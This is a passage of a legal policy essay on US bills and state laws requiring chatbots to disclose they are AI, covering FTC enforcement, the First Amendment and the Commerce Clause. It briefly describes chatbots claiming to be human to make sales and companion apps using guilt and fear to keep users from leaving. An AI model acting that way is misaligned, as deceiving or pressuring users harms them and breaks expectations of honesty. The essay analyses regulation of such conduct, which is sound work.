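Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act in 2018 and again in 2019, when the concern was automated accounts in elections. It would have directed the FTC to make social media companies require users to disclose bots that imitate people, and the FTC would have enforced that duty on the companies. A separate part, under election law, would have barred candidates and political parties from using such bots in political advertising. The bill apparently left state law alone, and it never left committee. None of the later bills discussed here is as useful against social media bots. The AI Labeling Act of 2023, from Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy, already focused on labels for AI-generated content and chatbots.

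The bills pending in late 2026 deal mostly with chatbots that talk to children. The GUARD Act, in full the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), has some of the strongest disclosure terms. It would require every covered chatbot to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and would prohibit it from claiming to be human or answering deceptively when asked. It would also ban AI companions for minors and require age checks to enforce the ban. The Judiciary Committee dropped a requirement to repeat the notice every 30 minutes when it unanimously approved the bill on April 30, 2026.

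The US Attorney General, rather than the FTC, would enforce the GUARD Act, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation. State attorneys general could seek injunctions. A company that left out the notice in 1,000 conversations could in theory owe $250 million.

The SAFE BOTs Act is part of the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that the House passed by 267 votes to 117 on June 29, 2026 (White, *US House passes the KIDS Act*). The text the House took up would require chatbot companies to tell minors that they are dealing with AI, both at the first interaction and whenever they ask (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This duty covers users the company knows or should know are minors. Companies would also need policies to ensure that a chatbot suggests a break after three uninterrupted hours. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that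 the FTC could seek fines and injunctions, as it does for rule violations, and that state attorneys general could sue for damages or restitution.

Senators Mark Kelly and Jim Justice introduced the Senior Chatbot Protection Act in July 2026. Despite its name, it would require notice to users of every age, at the start of a conversation and at regular intervals in long ones. It would also require companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from urging people to stay after they try to leave, or from using guilt and fear to keep them. De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using these tactics. This second requirement would change the law much more than the notice requirement, because the FTC would not need to show that users lost money or could not have avoided the pressure.

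| Bill | Notice that the chatbot is AI | Enforcers | Maximum federal fine | State laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUARD Act | Every conversation, plus no denial when asked | US Attorney General; states for injunctions | $250,000 per violation | Survive if at least as protective |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Minors only, at first use and when asked | FTC and state attorneys general | The FTC's usual fine for breaking a rule | Survive unless they conflict; stronger protection for minors allowed |
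| Senior Chatbot Protection Act | Every conversation and at regular intervals | FTC and state attorneys general | $50,000 per knowing or reckless violation, on top of other penalties | Survive if at least as protective |

The Senior Chatbot Protection Act would give a first offender 60 days to fix the problem and avoid a fine, which removes much of the deterrent. The grace period would not apply to intentional deception, so a company that instructed its bot never to disclose that it is AI probably could not use it, though a company whose bot began claiming to be human without being instructed to could.

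Several other bills overlap with these. The U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act* (2025) would require companion chatbots to show a pop-up at the start of a conversation and at least every 60 minutes, and the FTC would enforce it. The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, centers on family accounts that let parents control a child's use. In August 2026 the Commerce Committee added what the Office of Senator Curtis describes as regular, clear reminders that the user is talking to AI, then sent the bill to the full Senate. As introduced, the bill treated violations as unfair or deceptive acts and let state attorneys general sue, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*.

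At the same session, the committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would limit manipulative chatbot design and ban advertising to minors through chatbots. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that senators removed a provision that would have let individuals sue.

The People-First Chatbot Bill, a July draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would require the most detailed notice. The notice would appear before the chatbot's first output, every hour after that, and each time someone asks whether the chatbot is a real person. It would have to be in the language the user is using and no smaller than the largest text on the screen, which would rule out the small-type labels that Gausen and colleagues found on Character.AI and Claude.

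The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which Representative Laurel Lee introduced in July 2026, covers undisclosed bots that deceive website operators rather than shoppers. It would require web crawlers, which collect data from websites, to identify themselves and state their purpose, and the FTC could seek fines from violators, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee's bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026).

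None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027 will lapse. The Record described the KIDS Act as unlikely to pass the Senate. It also reported a wider disagreement over preemption, with most Republicans wanting federal law to displace state AI laws and Democrats opposed.

### What the bills would do about Emma

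The three bills in the table might not cover Emma. The GUARD Act and the Senior Chatbot Protection Act both exclude software that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. Neither bill defines contextualized replies, so a company that restricts its language model to questions about water filters could claim the exemption. The SAFE BOTs Act covers only minors and does not treat a website as a chatbot provider merely because the site has a chat function incidental to its main business.

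These exclusions protect small shops from rules designed for companion apps, but as a result the bills do least where people are most likely to be fooled. Users of a general AI service already know what it is, and a label did not make the chatbot less persuasive in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The bans on denial and manipulation would probably change more than the notices would. A bill aimed at undisclosed bots would work better if it dropped the exemption for narrow chatbots that sell something or have a human name or face.

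### Presidential control and the courts

The FTC has changed since the 2024 rules. Congress gave it five commissioners, whom the president could remove only for cause. By custom and law, the president's party held no more than three seats. In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding the limit on removal unconstitutional and overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners. Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) summarizes the decision.

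The commission appears to have had only two members, both Republicans, since Holyoak left in late 2025. Two members are enough to act, because the FTC's quorum is a majority of the commissioners in office, but either can block a rule by voting no. The president can also fire either of them for a vote he dislikes. When the Court let Slaughter's removal stand temporarily in 2025, Justice Elena Kagan warned that the president might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

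Presidential control might speed up a bot rule if a president wanted one. Nothing suggests the current president does, and Ferguson has said this is not the time for new AI laws. Presidential control also makes policy that depends on the agency's discretion less durable. Two commissioners could set aside the Rytr order with a vote. To repeal a trade regulation rule, they would have to repeat the Section 18 procedure, though they could stop enforcing the rule in the meantime. A statute that state attorneys general can enforce is harder to neglect, because a president cannot fire them.

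Courts also defer less to agencies since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine. Under *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A court reviewing a bot rule would now decide for itself what "deceptive" means. If the FTC declared every unlabelled bot deceptive, contrary to its longstanding position on pure omissions, a judge would not have to accept that reading merely because the word is ambiguous.

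*Loper Bright* probably matters less for the FTC than for many other agencies. The Court accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion to fill in a statute's details, and Section 18 expressly authorizes the FTC to define unfair or deceptive practices. Judges must also still uphold factual findings supported by substantial evidence, such as a finding that a third of customers took a bot for a person. The FTC's safest course is therefore to keep the accepted definition of deception and concentrate on surveying whether customers mistake bots for people. Congress would not need such a survey because, subject to the First Amendment, it can require a label even if leaving it off deceives no one.

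## First Amendment limits on bot rules

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it, and a labeling rule makes a company say something it might prefer not to say. Courts will probably uphold a label that corrects a false impression in a sale. They would be much more skeptical of the same label on a political account, and even more skeptical of a rule about how a chatbot may talk to people.

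### Whose speech a bot's output is

People who write software, use it or read its output have constitutional rights, though the software itself does not. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, agree with most scholars that the First Amendment probably covers automated speech. A programmer speaks through a program much as an author speaks through a book, even if she cannot predict what her bot will post next. Readers also have a right to receive information, whether a person or a program produced it. The law professor Tim Wu takes a narrower view and would exclude purely functional output, such as that of a car alarm or mapping software, but a sales pitch clearly does not fit that exception.

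A company that invokes this right may have to admit that it controls the bot in order to claim the bot's words as its own expression. *I Smell a Bot* points out that this admission could help prove an intent to mislead. It would also make it hard for the company to argue, as Air Canada seemed to, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Courts have so far avoided a firm answer on whether chatbot output is speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the Florida lawsuit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. The company had compared its chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway replied that the comparison did not explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Courthouse News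 quoted her. She said only that she was not prepared to hold that chatbot output is speech "at this stage", though some reports took this as a ruling that it is not. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, the Free Speech Center reported. The parties settled before she had to rule further on the question.

The same month, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely called an embezzler. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the judge applied the demanding fault standard the Constitution requires for public figures, without deciding whether the output was speech. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss a similar suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A Florida case may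 answer the speech question more clearly. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University, and OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in its defense.

Commentators are less cautious than the judges. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that a developer exercises editorial control when it selects training data and sets guardrails, much as a social network does when it arranges posts. Techdirt makes the same argument against the FTC's 2026 proposal on undisclosed steering. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* instead relies on the view that a language model has no communicative intent and so does not speak. That may be true of the model, but its readers still have First Amendment rights. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a better doubt about editorial control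 in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the case on which Barthold relies, when she asked whether a company that leaves content decisions to an AI tool has made an expressive choice at all.

Even if the courts decide that nothing Emma says is speech, a labeling rule raises a First Amendment question because the government is forcing the water-filter company to say, "You're chatting with an AI assistant." Whether a chatbot's output is speech matters much more when a rule limits what the chatbot may say.

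### Misleading advertising and the three tests

The Supreme Court protects advertising because it gives consumers useful information. Misleading advertising does not do this, so the First Amendment does not protect it, and the FTC can order a company to stop it.

The First Amendment often protects lies told outside commerce. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor. Under the lead opinion, the government may still punish lies told to obtain money. A company whose bot claims to be human to sell a service plan therefore has a much weaker First Amendment defense than an activist whose bot makes the same claim while arguing about zoning.

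The First Amendment limits the remedies the FTC can impose, even on a company that has deceived consumers. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit agreed that a juice company had made misleading health claims. It let the FTC require one clinical trial before the company made further claims about treating disease, but found no justification for requiring two in every case.

When speech is not misleading, or when the government wants to compel a statement, courts choose among the three tests described in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). Most disclosure laws survive the first test in the table, and few laws survive the last.

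| Test | Where it usually applies | What the government must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Zauderer* | Factual disclosures by businesses | The statement is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the government's interest, and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Limits on commercial speech that is not misleading | The interest is substantial, and the rule directly advances it without going further than necessary |
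| Strict scrutiny | Political speech, and most other rules based on what is said | The interest is compelling, and the rule is narrowly tailored to it |

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose those potential costs. In *Central Hudson* (1980), a New York regulator had banned electric companies from promoting electricity use. The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest, but struck down the ban because it also covered advertising that would not have increased energy use.

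### Where *Zauderer* stops

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned two notices that California required of pregnancy centers, most of which opposed abortion. One required licensed clinics to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that *Zauderer* did not apply to this notice because it described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic.

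The second notice, which required centers without a medical license to say so, was more like a bot label. The Court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because it thought the notice failed even that test. California had no evidence that women were mistaken about the centers, and the notice was burdensome because its 29 words had to appear in advertising in as many as 13 languages. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have carried far more of the state's text than the center's.

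An AI label has some advantages over both notices. It states a fact about the company's own service, and hardly anyone disputes that a language model is software. But after *NIFLA*, a legislature should collect evidence that customers mistake chatbots for people and keep the notice short. A company could challenge the large hourly notices in the People-First Chatbot Bill much more easily than a single line above the first message.

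Lower courts have since extended *NIFLA* beyond politics. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's notice about cellphone radiation in 2019, but that later panels rejected cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk. They suggest judges may be more wary of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works.

Recent rulings on warnings fit that pattern. A federal judge blocked a Colorado law on telling minors about the health effects of social media (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). Another federal judge blocked a Texas food-labeling law that its opponents had challenged partly as compelled speech (FDA Law Blog, *Federal Court Preliminarily Enjoins Texas Labeling Law*, 2026). The trade association NetChoice, which won the Colorado ruling, has since sued over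 New York's social media warnings. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, accuses the state of making websites speak for it.

Requiring a bot to say "This is an AI" is on the safer side of the line that Sokhansanj and Arnold describe. Requiring a message that urges minors to take a break, as the SAFE BOTs Act does, is closer to the other side because the message implies the product is bad for them. The free-speech group FIRE objects even to New York's requirement that companion chatbots remind users they are not human. That objection is weaker against one reminder at the start than against one every hour.

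### A duty on sales bots

A rule requiring sales bots to identify themselves has the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Lamo and Calo compare it to the FTC's requirement that influencers disclose when a company is paying them, and they doubt that the label would detract from a commercial message. The 2019 telephone experiment suggests that it would, since early disclosure eliminated most of the bot's sales. A company might cite that result as proof of an undue burden, but the argument would probably hurt the company's case, because the result also shows how much it mattered to customers that the seller was a bot.

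The most useful recent ruling for this kind of rule concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he ruled for the state although he saw the law as imposing a direct duty to inform the public, which Ninth Circuit precedent generally treats as regulating the content of speech. He did not apply strict scrutiny because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech that helped buyers compare models.

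Bernal then applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*. He reasoned, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that AB 2013 was even further from misleading advertising, the original context of *Zauderer*, than an earlier case in which the Supreme Court had discussed which test to apply. He also warned that xAI might still win in the end. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where a brief described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argued that such laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

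Under Bernal's approach, the test for a bot label could depend on how the company presents the bot. If a chatbot called Emma has a woman's name and photograph, the label corrects a misleading impression, so *Zauderer* applies even on its narrowest reading. An anonymous box marked "Chat" may not mislead anyone, so a judge might apply *Central Hudson* instead. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a government defending a rule under that test must show that the harm is real and that the rule will materially reduce it.

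Congress may therefore need a survey of customers after all. If 3,500 of 10,000 shoppers believe an unlabelled chat box connects them to staff, that is strong evidence for the label. If only 150 believe it, the company will argue that the label addresses a problem very few shoppers have. The government could answer that adding one short line costs almost nothing, which would probably be enough under *Zauderer* but might not be under *Central Hudson*.

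### A duty on all bots

A law requiring every bot to identify itself would also cover political accounts, jokes and art. Lamo and Calo point out that the government would need a separate justification for each, since preventing deception in sales does not justify labeling a poem. They call the result "a sort of Frankenstein's monster of government interests". Their example is @MagicRealismBot, an account that posts short fantastical storylines and may or may not be automated. If that uncertainty is part of the work, a label damages it, and the artist has no other way to create the same effect.

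The law might also fail to prevent the harm that inspired it. Political bots do much of their damage by acting in large numbers, which can make a candidate look popular or flood a discussion with abuse. A thousand labelled accounts can still flood a discussion, which weakens the case that requiring labels serves a compelling interest.

Lamo and Calo's most original objection is that a bot-labelling law, though it requires no one to give their name, could unmask anonymous human speakers when it is enforced. The Supreme Court has long protected anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a law that required campaign leaflets to carry their author's name. Suppose an anonymous Twitter account keeps criticizing a local politician, who tells a prosecutor that it is an unlabelled bot. The prosecutor can find out only by identifying whoever runs the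 account. If a person has been writing the posts herself, she loses her anonymity even though she broke no law.

Holding a conversation no longer reliably shows that a person is human. Lamo and Calo thought it did in 2019, so they considered the problem still manageable. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, participants judged real people to be human only 67 percent of the time. At that rate, a critic wrongly accused of being a bot who had five minutes to convince a stranger would fail about one time in three.

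The prosecutor would still bear the burden of proving that the account was a bot, and legislators could further reduce the danger to anonymous speakers. Lamo and Calo suggest letting a platform or another third party certify that an account belongs to a human without revealing whose it is, and penalizing people who make false accusations to silence someone. A law could also borrow from New Jersey's *Dendrite* test for defamation suits. Under that test, the plaintiff must notify the anonymous speaker and produce evidence for every part of the claim, and the court then weighs the harm to each side before allowing anyone to reveal the speaker's name. In 2019, none of the proposed bot laws included such protections.

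Lamo and Calo also fear that a general law would lead platforms to ban bots altogether to avoid disputes, and that foreign governments would use American labels to find and block automated criticism. The Knight Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that imprecise labeling laws could suppress the voices they are meant to protect. These effects might not violate the First Amendment, because private companies or other countries would do the blocking, but they are good reasons to write a narrower law.

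### Would California's law survive?

*I Smell a Bot* concludes that California's 2018 bot law would probably survive a challenge. Much of Lamo and Calo's argument is compatible with this conclusion, because they mainly object to a law covering all bots, and California's covers only bots used to deceive people about sales or votes. The comment makes a strong case for the sales provision, because the First Amendment doesn't protect deceptive commercial speech and the intent requirement exempts companies that confuse people by accident.

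The half about votes is more vulnerable. The comment relies on *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules making political advertisers identify themselves. It argues that a bot label demands less, because the bot has to disclose only that it is a bot, not who runs it. In the comment's words, the puppet has "to acknowledge its strings, not point at the puppet master". Lamo and Calo accept that protecting elections can justify a label on electioneering bots. But the comment's argument does not answer their point about enforcement, because an investigator checking whether an account is a bot will usually find out who runs it.

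Two of the comment's other arguments are weak. It argues that the law regulates only a method of communication, but the duty depends on what the bot is discussing, such as a purchase or an election. Lamo and Calo note that the Supreme Court treats a law aimed at particular subjects as content-based. The comment also suggests that automated speech contributes too little to public debate to deserve full protection. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court refused to create new categories of unprotected speech by weighing the speech's value in this way.

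The comment treats *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) as a useful precedent for opponents of California's law, but overlooks some help the case offers the state. The Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of the money reached the charity. Even while applying strict scrutiny, it said in a footnote that the state could still require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. Like a bot label, that disclosure identifies who is asking.

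The comment recommends dropping the political half and widening the commercial half to cover bots that attract clicks for advertising revenue. Lamo and Calo would also start with commercial bots. By contrast, Feinstein's federal bill would have barred candidates and parties from using bots that imitate people. Cato Institute's *New Bill Would Ban Internet Bots Speech* compared this to banning megaphones at rallies. The comparison is fair, since the bill would have banned those bots even if they were honestly labeled.

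### What a rule against consumer deception leaves out

A rule against deceiving consumers is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a general bot law because it covers the speech with the least protection and the harm that is easiest to prove. It also largely avoids the problem of unmasking anonymous speakers, since a company that takes customers' money can seldom claim a right to hide its identity. Anonymous reviews are an exception, because if a restaurant accuses a harsh critic of being a competitor's bot, an investigation could reveal an ordinary diner's identity.

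The tradeoff is that the rule does not cover political bots that sell nothing, whether a volunteer or a foreign government runs them. Widening the rule to cover clicks would reach some political accounts that exist to earn advertising revenue, but it would still miss the most committed propagandists, who are not motivated by money.

### A ban on manipulative design

The Senior Chatbot Protection Act would require companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from using guilt or fear to keep people talking. A regulator could enforce this requirement only by reading what the chatbot said. If a chatbot's output is speech, the requirement regulates content, and a court would apply strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. A conversation, like a novel, does not become commercial speech just because someone pays for it.

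Two Supreme Court decisions from 2011 would help the companies. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a drug marketing case, it held that a state may not burden speech because the state finds it too persuasive. The experiments on chatbot persuasion therefore don't justify a ban by themselves. EFF, a digital rights group that defends users' right to receive chatbot output, accepts that the government can regulate chatbots if it tailors the rules to the harm.

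Courts have ruled differently on laws governing social media design. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against features that platforms know can have harmful effects, because it prohibited too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to stop California from enforcing its limits on personalized feeds against TikTok, Meta and YouTube.

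The most encouraging ruling for the FTC came from a Kentucky state court, which let the attorney general sue TikTok under the state's consumer protection act. According to State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*, the suit challenges features such as autoplay and infinite scrolling and alleges that TikTok misled parents about its safety tools. The court rejected TikTok's First Amendment defense at an early stage. That ruling may not extend to a chatbot's guilt-inducing farewell, because the farewell works only through its words, whereas autoplay works the same way regardless of a video's content.

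The FTC would do better to focus on payment. A chatbot that pleads with a user who is canceling a subscription is talking about a transaction, so the government could argue that *Central Hudson* applies instead of strict scrutiny. A rule could avoid the need for that argument by requiring companies to process every cancellation immediately, whatever the chatbot says. This would save users the two extra months' fees in the earlier example. It would not help people who are only logging off for the night, which is the kind of farewell De Freitas and colleagues studied.

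## The case for federal rather than state action

On October 14, 2026, the day the FTC sent its document demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, eight states sued OpenAI and 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies. Neither action required a federal bot law. Anyone arguing for federal action therefore has to show what the states cannot do well, and say whether Congress should add a federal rule to the state laws or replace those laws.

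### What state laws require

California's 2018 bot law, SB 1001, is one of the hardest of these laws to violate. According to the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person using a bot violates it only if they intend to mislead people about what the bot is, and do so to knowingly deceive them about "the content of the communication" in order to make a sale or influence a vote. The company behind Emma, the invented sales chatbot, may have wanted customers to think Emma was human. But Emma's statements about the service plan were true, so the company could argue that it deceived nobody about the content.

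Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers bots on retail websites. ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, a note for California trial lawyers, reads it as limited to platforms with at least 10 million users, which would exclude them. An article in the National Law Review assumes that the law covers customer-service bots. The text favors the wider reading, because the ban applies to bots "online", which the law defines to include any public website. The 10 million figure is part of the definition of a different term, which the ban does not use. A company could still argue that a chat window is not a bot, which the law defines as an "automated online account".

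California's SB 1001 does not say who enforces it. Perkins Coie reads it as expressly empowering the attorney general to seek fines of up to $2,500 per violation, but the text contains no such clause. That figure probably comes from California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over any unlawful business practice. ABTL thought courts were unlikely to let individuals sue under SB 1001 directly, and inferred from the legislature's cost estimate that the state expected enforcement to take less than one full-time lawyer's time. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), a bill numbered AB 410, would have dropped the intent requirements and let public lawyers seek $1,000 per violation, but it stalled in committee in August 2025.

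Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business must disclose that a customer is dealing with AI only if the customer clearly and unambiguously asks. Licensed professionals must disclose this without being asked when they use AI for high-risk matters such as medical advice. The state cannot enforce these duties against a business whose AI identifies itself at the start and throughout the interaction, so the law rewards companies that do more than the minimum. The law also bars companies from arguing in their defense that the AI made the statement, as Air Canada seemed to do.

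Maine's law comes closest to a rule against undisclosed sales bots. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits using a chatbot in trade in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human, unless the business gives clear and conspicuous notice. The state does not have to prove intent or materiality, so Emma's name and photograph would probably be enough. Fines, which can reach $10,000 per violation, are harder to obtain. Under the Maine Legislature's *Injunction; procedures*, the attorney general must prove that the conduct was both intentional and unfair or deceptive, even if another statute already declares it an unfair practice. Maine could therefore quite easily order the filter company to label Emma, but to fine the company, it would have to prove much of what the FTC would.

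Most of the newer laws concern companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found such laws in force in New York, California and Hawaii, with nine more due to take effect in 2027. All 12 require disclosure and a procedure for responding to suicidal users. All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that serve business purposes, so those 11 laws do not cover Emma.

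| Law | When it applies | Main duty | Who can sue | Money at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1001 (2018) | A bot meant to deceive people about a sale or vote | Disclose that it is a bot | Not stated | Not stated |
| Utah (2024, amended 2025) | A customer clearly asks | Disclose that it is AI | State consumer protection division | $2,500 per violation |
| Maine (2025) | A sales chatbot that may pass as human | Clear notice | Attorney general; buyers who lose money | $10,000 per intentional violation |
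| New York companion law (2025) | Any companion chatbot | Notice at the start and every three hours | Attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 (2025) | A companion chatbot that may pass as human, or has a user known to be a minor | Notice; reminders every three hours for minors | Injured users | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
| Washington (2027) | Any companion chatbot | Notice at the start and every three hours, hourly for minors; no claim to be human | Attorney general; injured consumers | Damages and legal fees |
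| New York minors' law (2027) | A minor uses a companion or similar chatbot | None of 12 "unsafe" features | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation |

The New York law on minors, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, is the most intrusive of the seven. The law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bans flattery, claims to feel human emotions, and the use of personal information that the child shared more than 12 hours earlier. California passed a law in September requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

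Utah, Maine and Washington make a breach of their bot laws a violation of their general consumer protection acts, so existing investigators and remedies cover the new duties. In Washington, those remedies include lawsuits by consumers (Mayer Brown 2026). New York's laws and SB 243 have their own enforcement clauses. Public Citizen's *Model State Law* resembles Maine's but would make an undisclosed chatbot an unfair or deceptive practice whether or not it misled anyone. Each consumer could recover actual losses plus up to $1,000, with a $10 million cap on class actions.

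### Bots that cannot tell where their users are

A bot can talk to people in every state at once, and the company running it may not know where any of them is. People travel, and software that hides a user's location can make someone in Boston appear to be in Denver. If the company must follow the law of the user's state, it then has to guess which law applies.

This is a small problem for most sellers. The filter company needs an address to deliver a filter, and a companion app that charges for a subscription usually has billing details. A company that is still unsure can show the label to everyone at almost no cost.

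The problem is more serious for a bot that posts publicly, because readers in every state see the same post. The strictest state effectively sets the labeling rule for the whole country. That is a good argument for Congress setting the rule instead, but many of these bots sell nothing, so a federal rule based on Section 5 would not cover them.

### The cost of different duties

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and describes an increasingly fragmented set of duties. Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025) argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* that Congress needs to displace intrusive state AI laws. They quote a law-and-economics argument that fragmented regulation will impose substantial costs without achieving the promised consumer protection.

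State labeling rules differ less than the number of bills suggests. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that states are converging on similar laws. Five states require a reminder every three hours for all users, and four require one every three hours only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. A company that followed the Connecticut and Washington schedule everywhere would meet the reminder frequency requirements of all 11 states.

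Other differences cost companies more. According to Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover almost any conversational AI open to the public, while other states cover only chatbots that can sustain a relationship. Even the narrower definitions may cover more than legislators intended. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty could be regulated in Washington as a companion service. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages. Connecticut forbids a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, so the company has to consider what the chatbot might do as well as what it has done.

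These costs fall hardest on small companies because they are largely fixed. Suppose legal review and testing cost $25,000 for each of 12 states. The $300,000 total is three cents per user for an app with ten million users and $30 per user for an app with 10,000.

The technology industry is responsible for some of the variation among state laws. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. A federal bill would replace many negotiations over exemptions with one. This would cost all sides less, but any exemption that industry lobbyists won would apply nationwide.

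### What the Commerce Clause leaves to the states

Companies can also make these complaints in court. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from that power a limit on state laws that burden interstate trade, even if Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. A state generally may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), even a neutral law is invalid if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

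Challengers once had a broader argument, well suited to the internet, that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law against sending harmful material to minors online, partly because people who posted material could not reliably keep New Yorkers from seeing it.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) removed most of the support for that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would have to change their barns. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has such effects outside the state. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the older cases had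 involved states trying to give their own businesses or consumers an advantage.

The producers also lost under *Pike*, by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed about why. Gorsuch and two other justices thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections. Six justices, including all four dissenters, accepted that courts can weigh burdens against benefits of that kind. A company can therefore bring a *Pike* claim against a bot law, but it needs evidence of a heavy burden on interstate trade.

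An AI label is unlikely to provide that evidence. Washington's highest court considered a comparable duty in *State v. Heckel* (2001), after an Oregon man sent mass emails with misleading subject lines to sell a booklet. The court upheld the state's ban on such emails, reasoning that requiring truthfulness helps trade more than it hinders it. It was also not persuaded that senders would struggle to know which addresses belonged to Washingtonians, since they could check a registry.

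A company would have a better case if two states imposed duties that it could not meet at the same time. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. No state appears to forbid a bot from identifying itself, so the label laws do not conflict. Age-check laws could conflict, because New York's 2026 law requires companies to delete the information they use to check a user's age, and another state might require them to keep it as proof of compliance. Even then, a company might be able to keep separate systems for users in each state.

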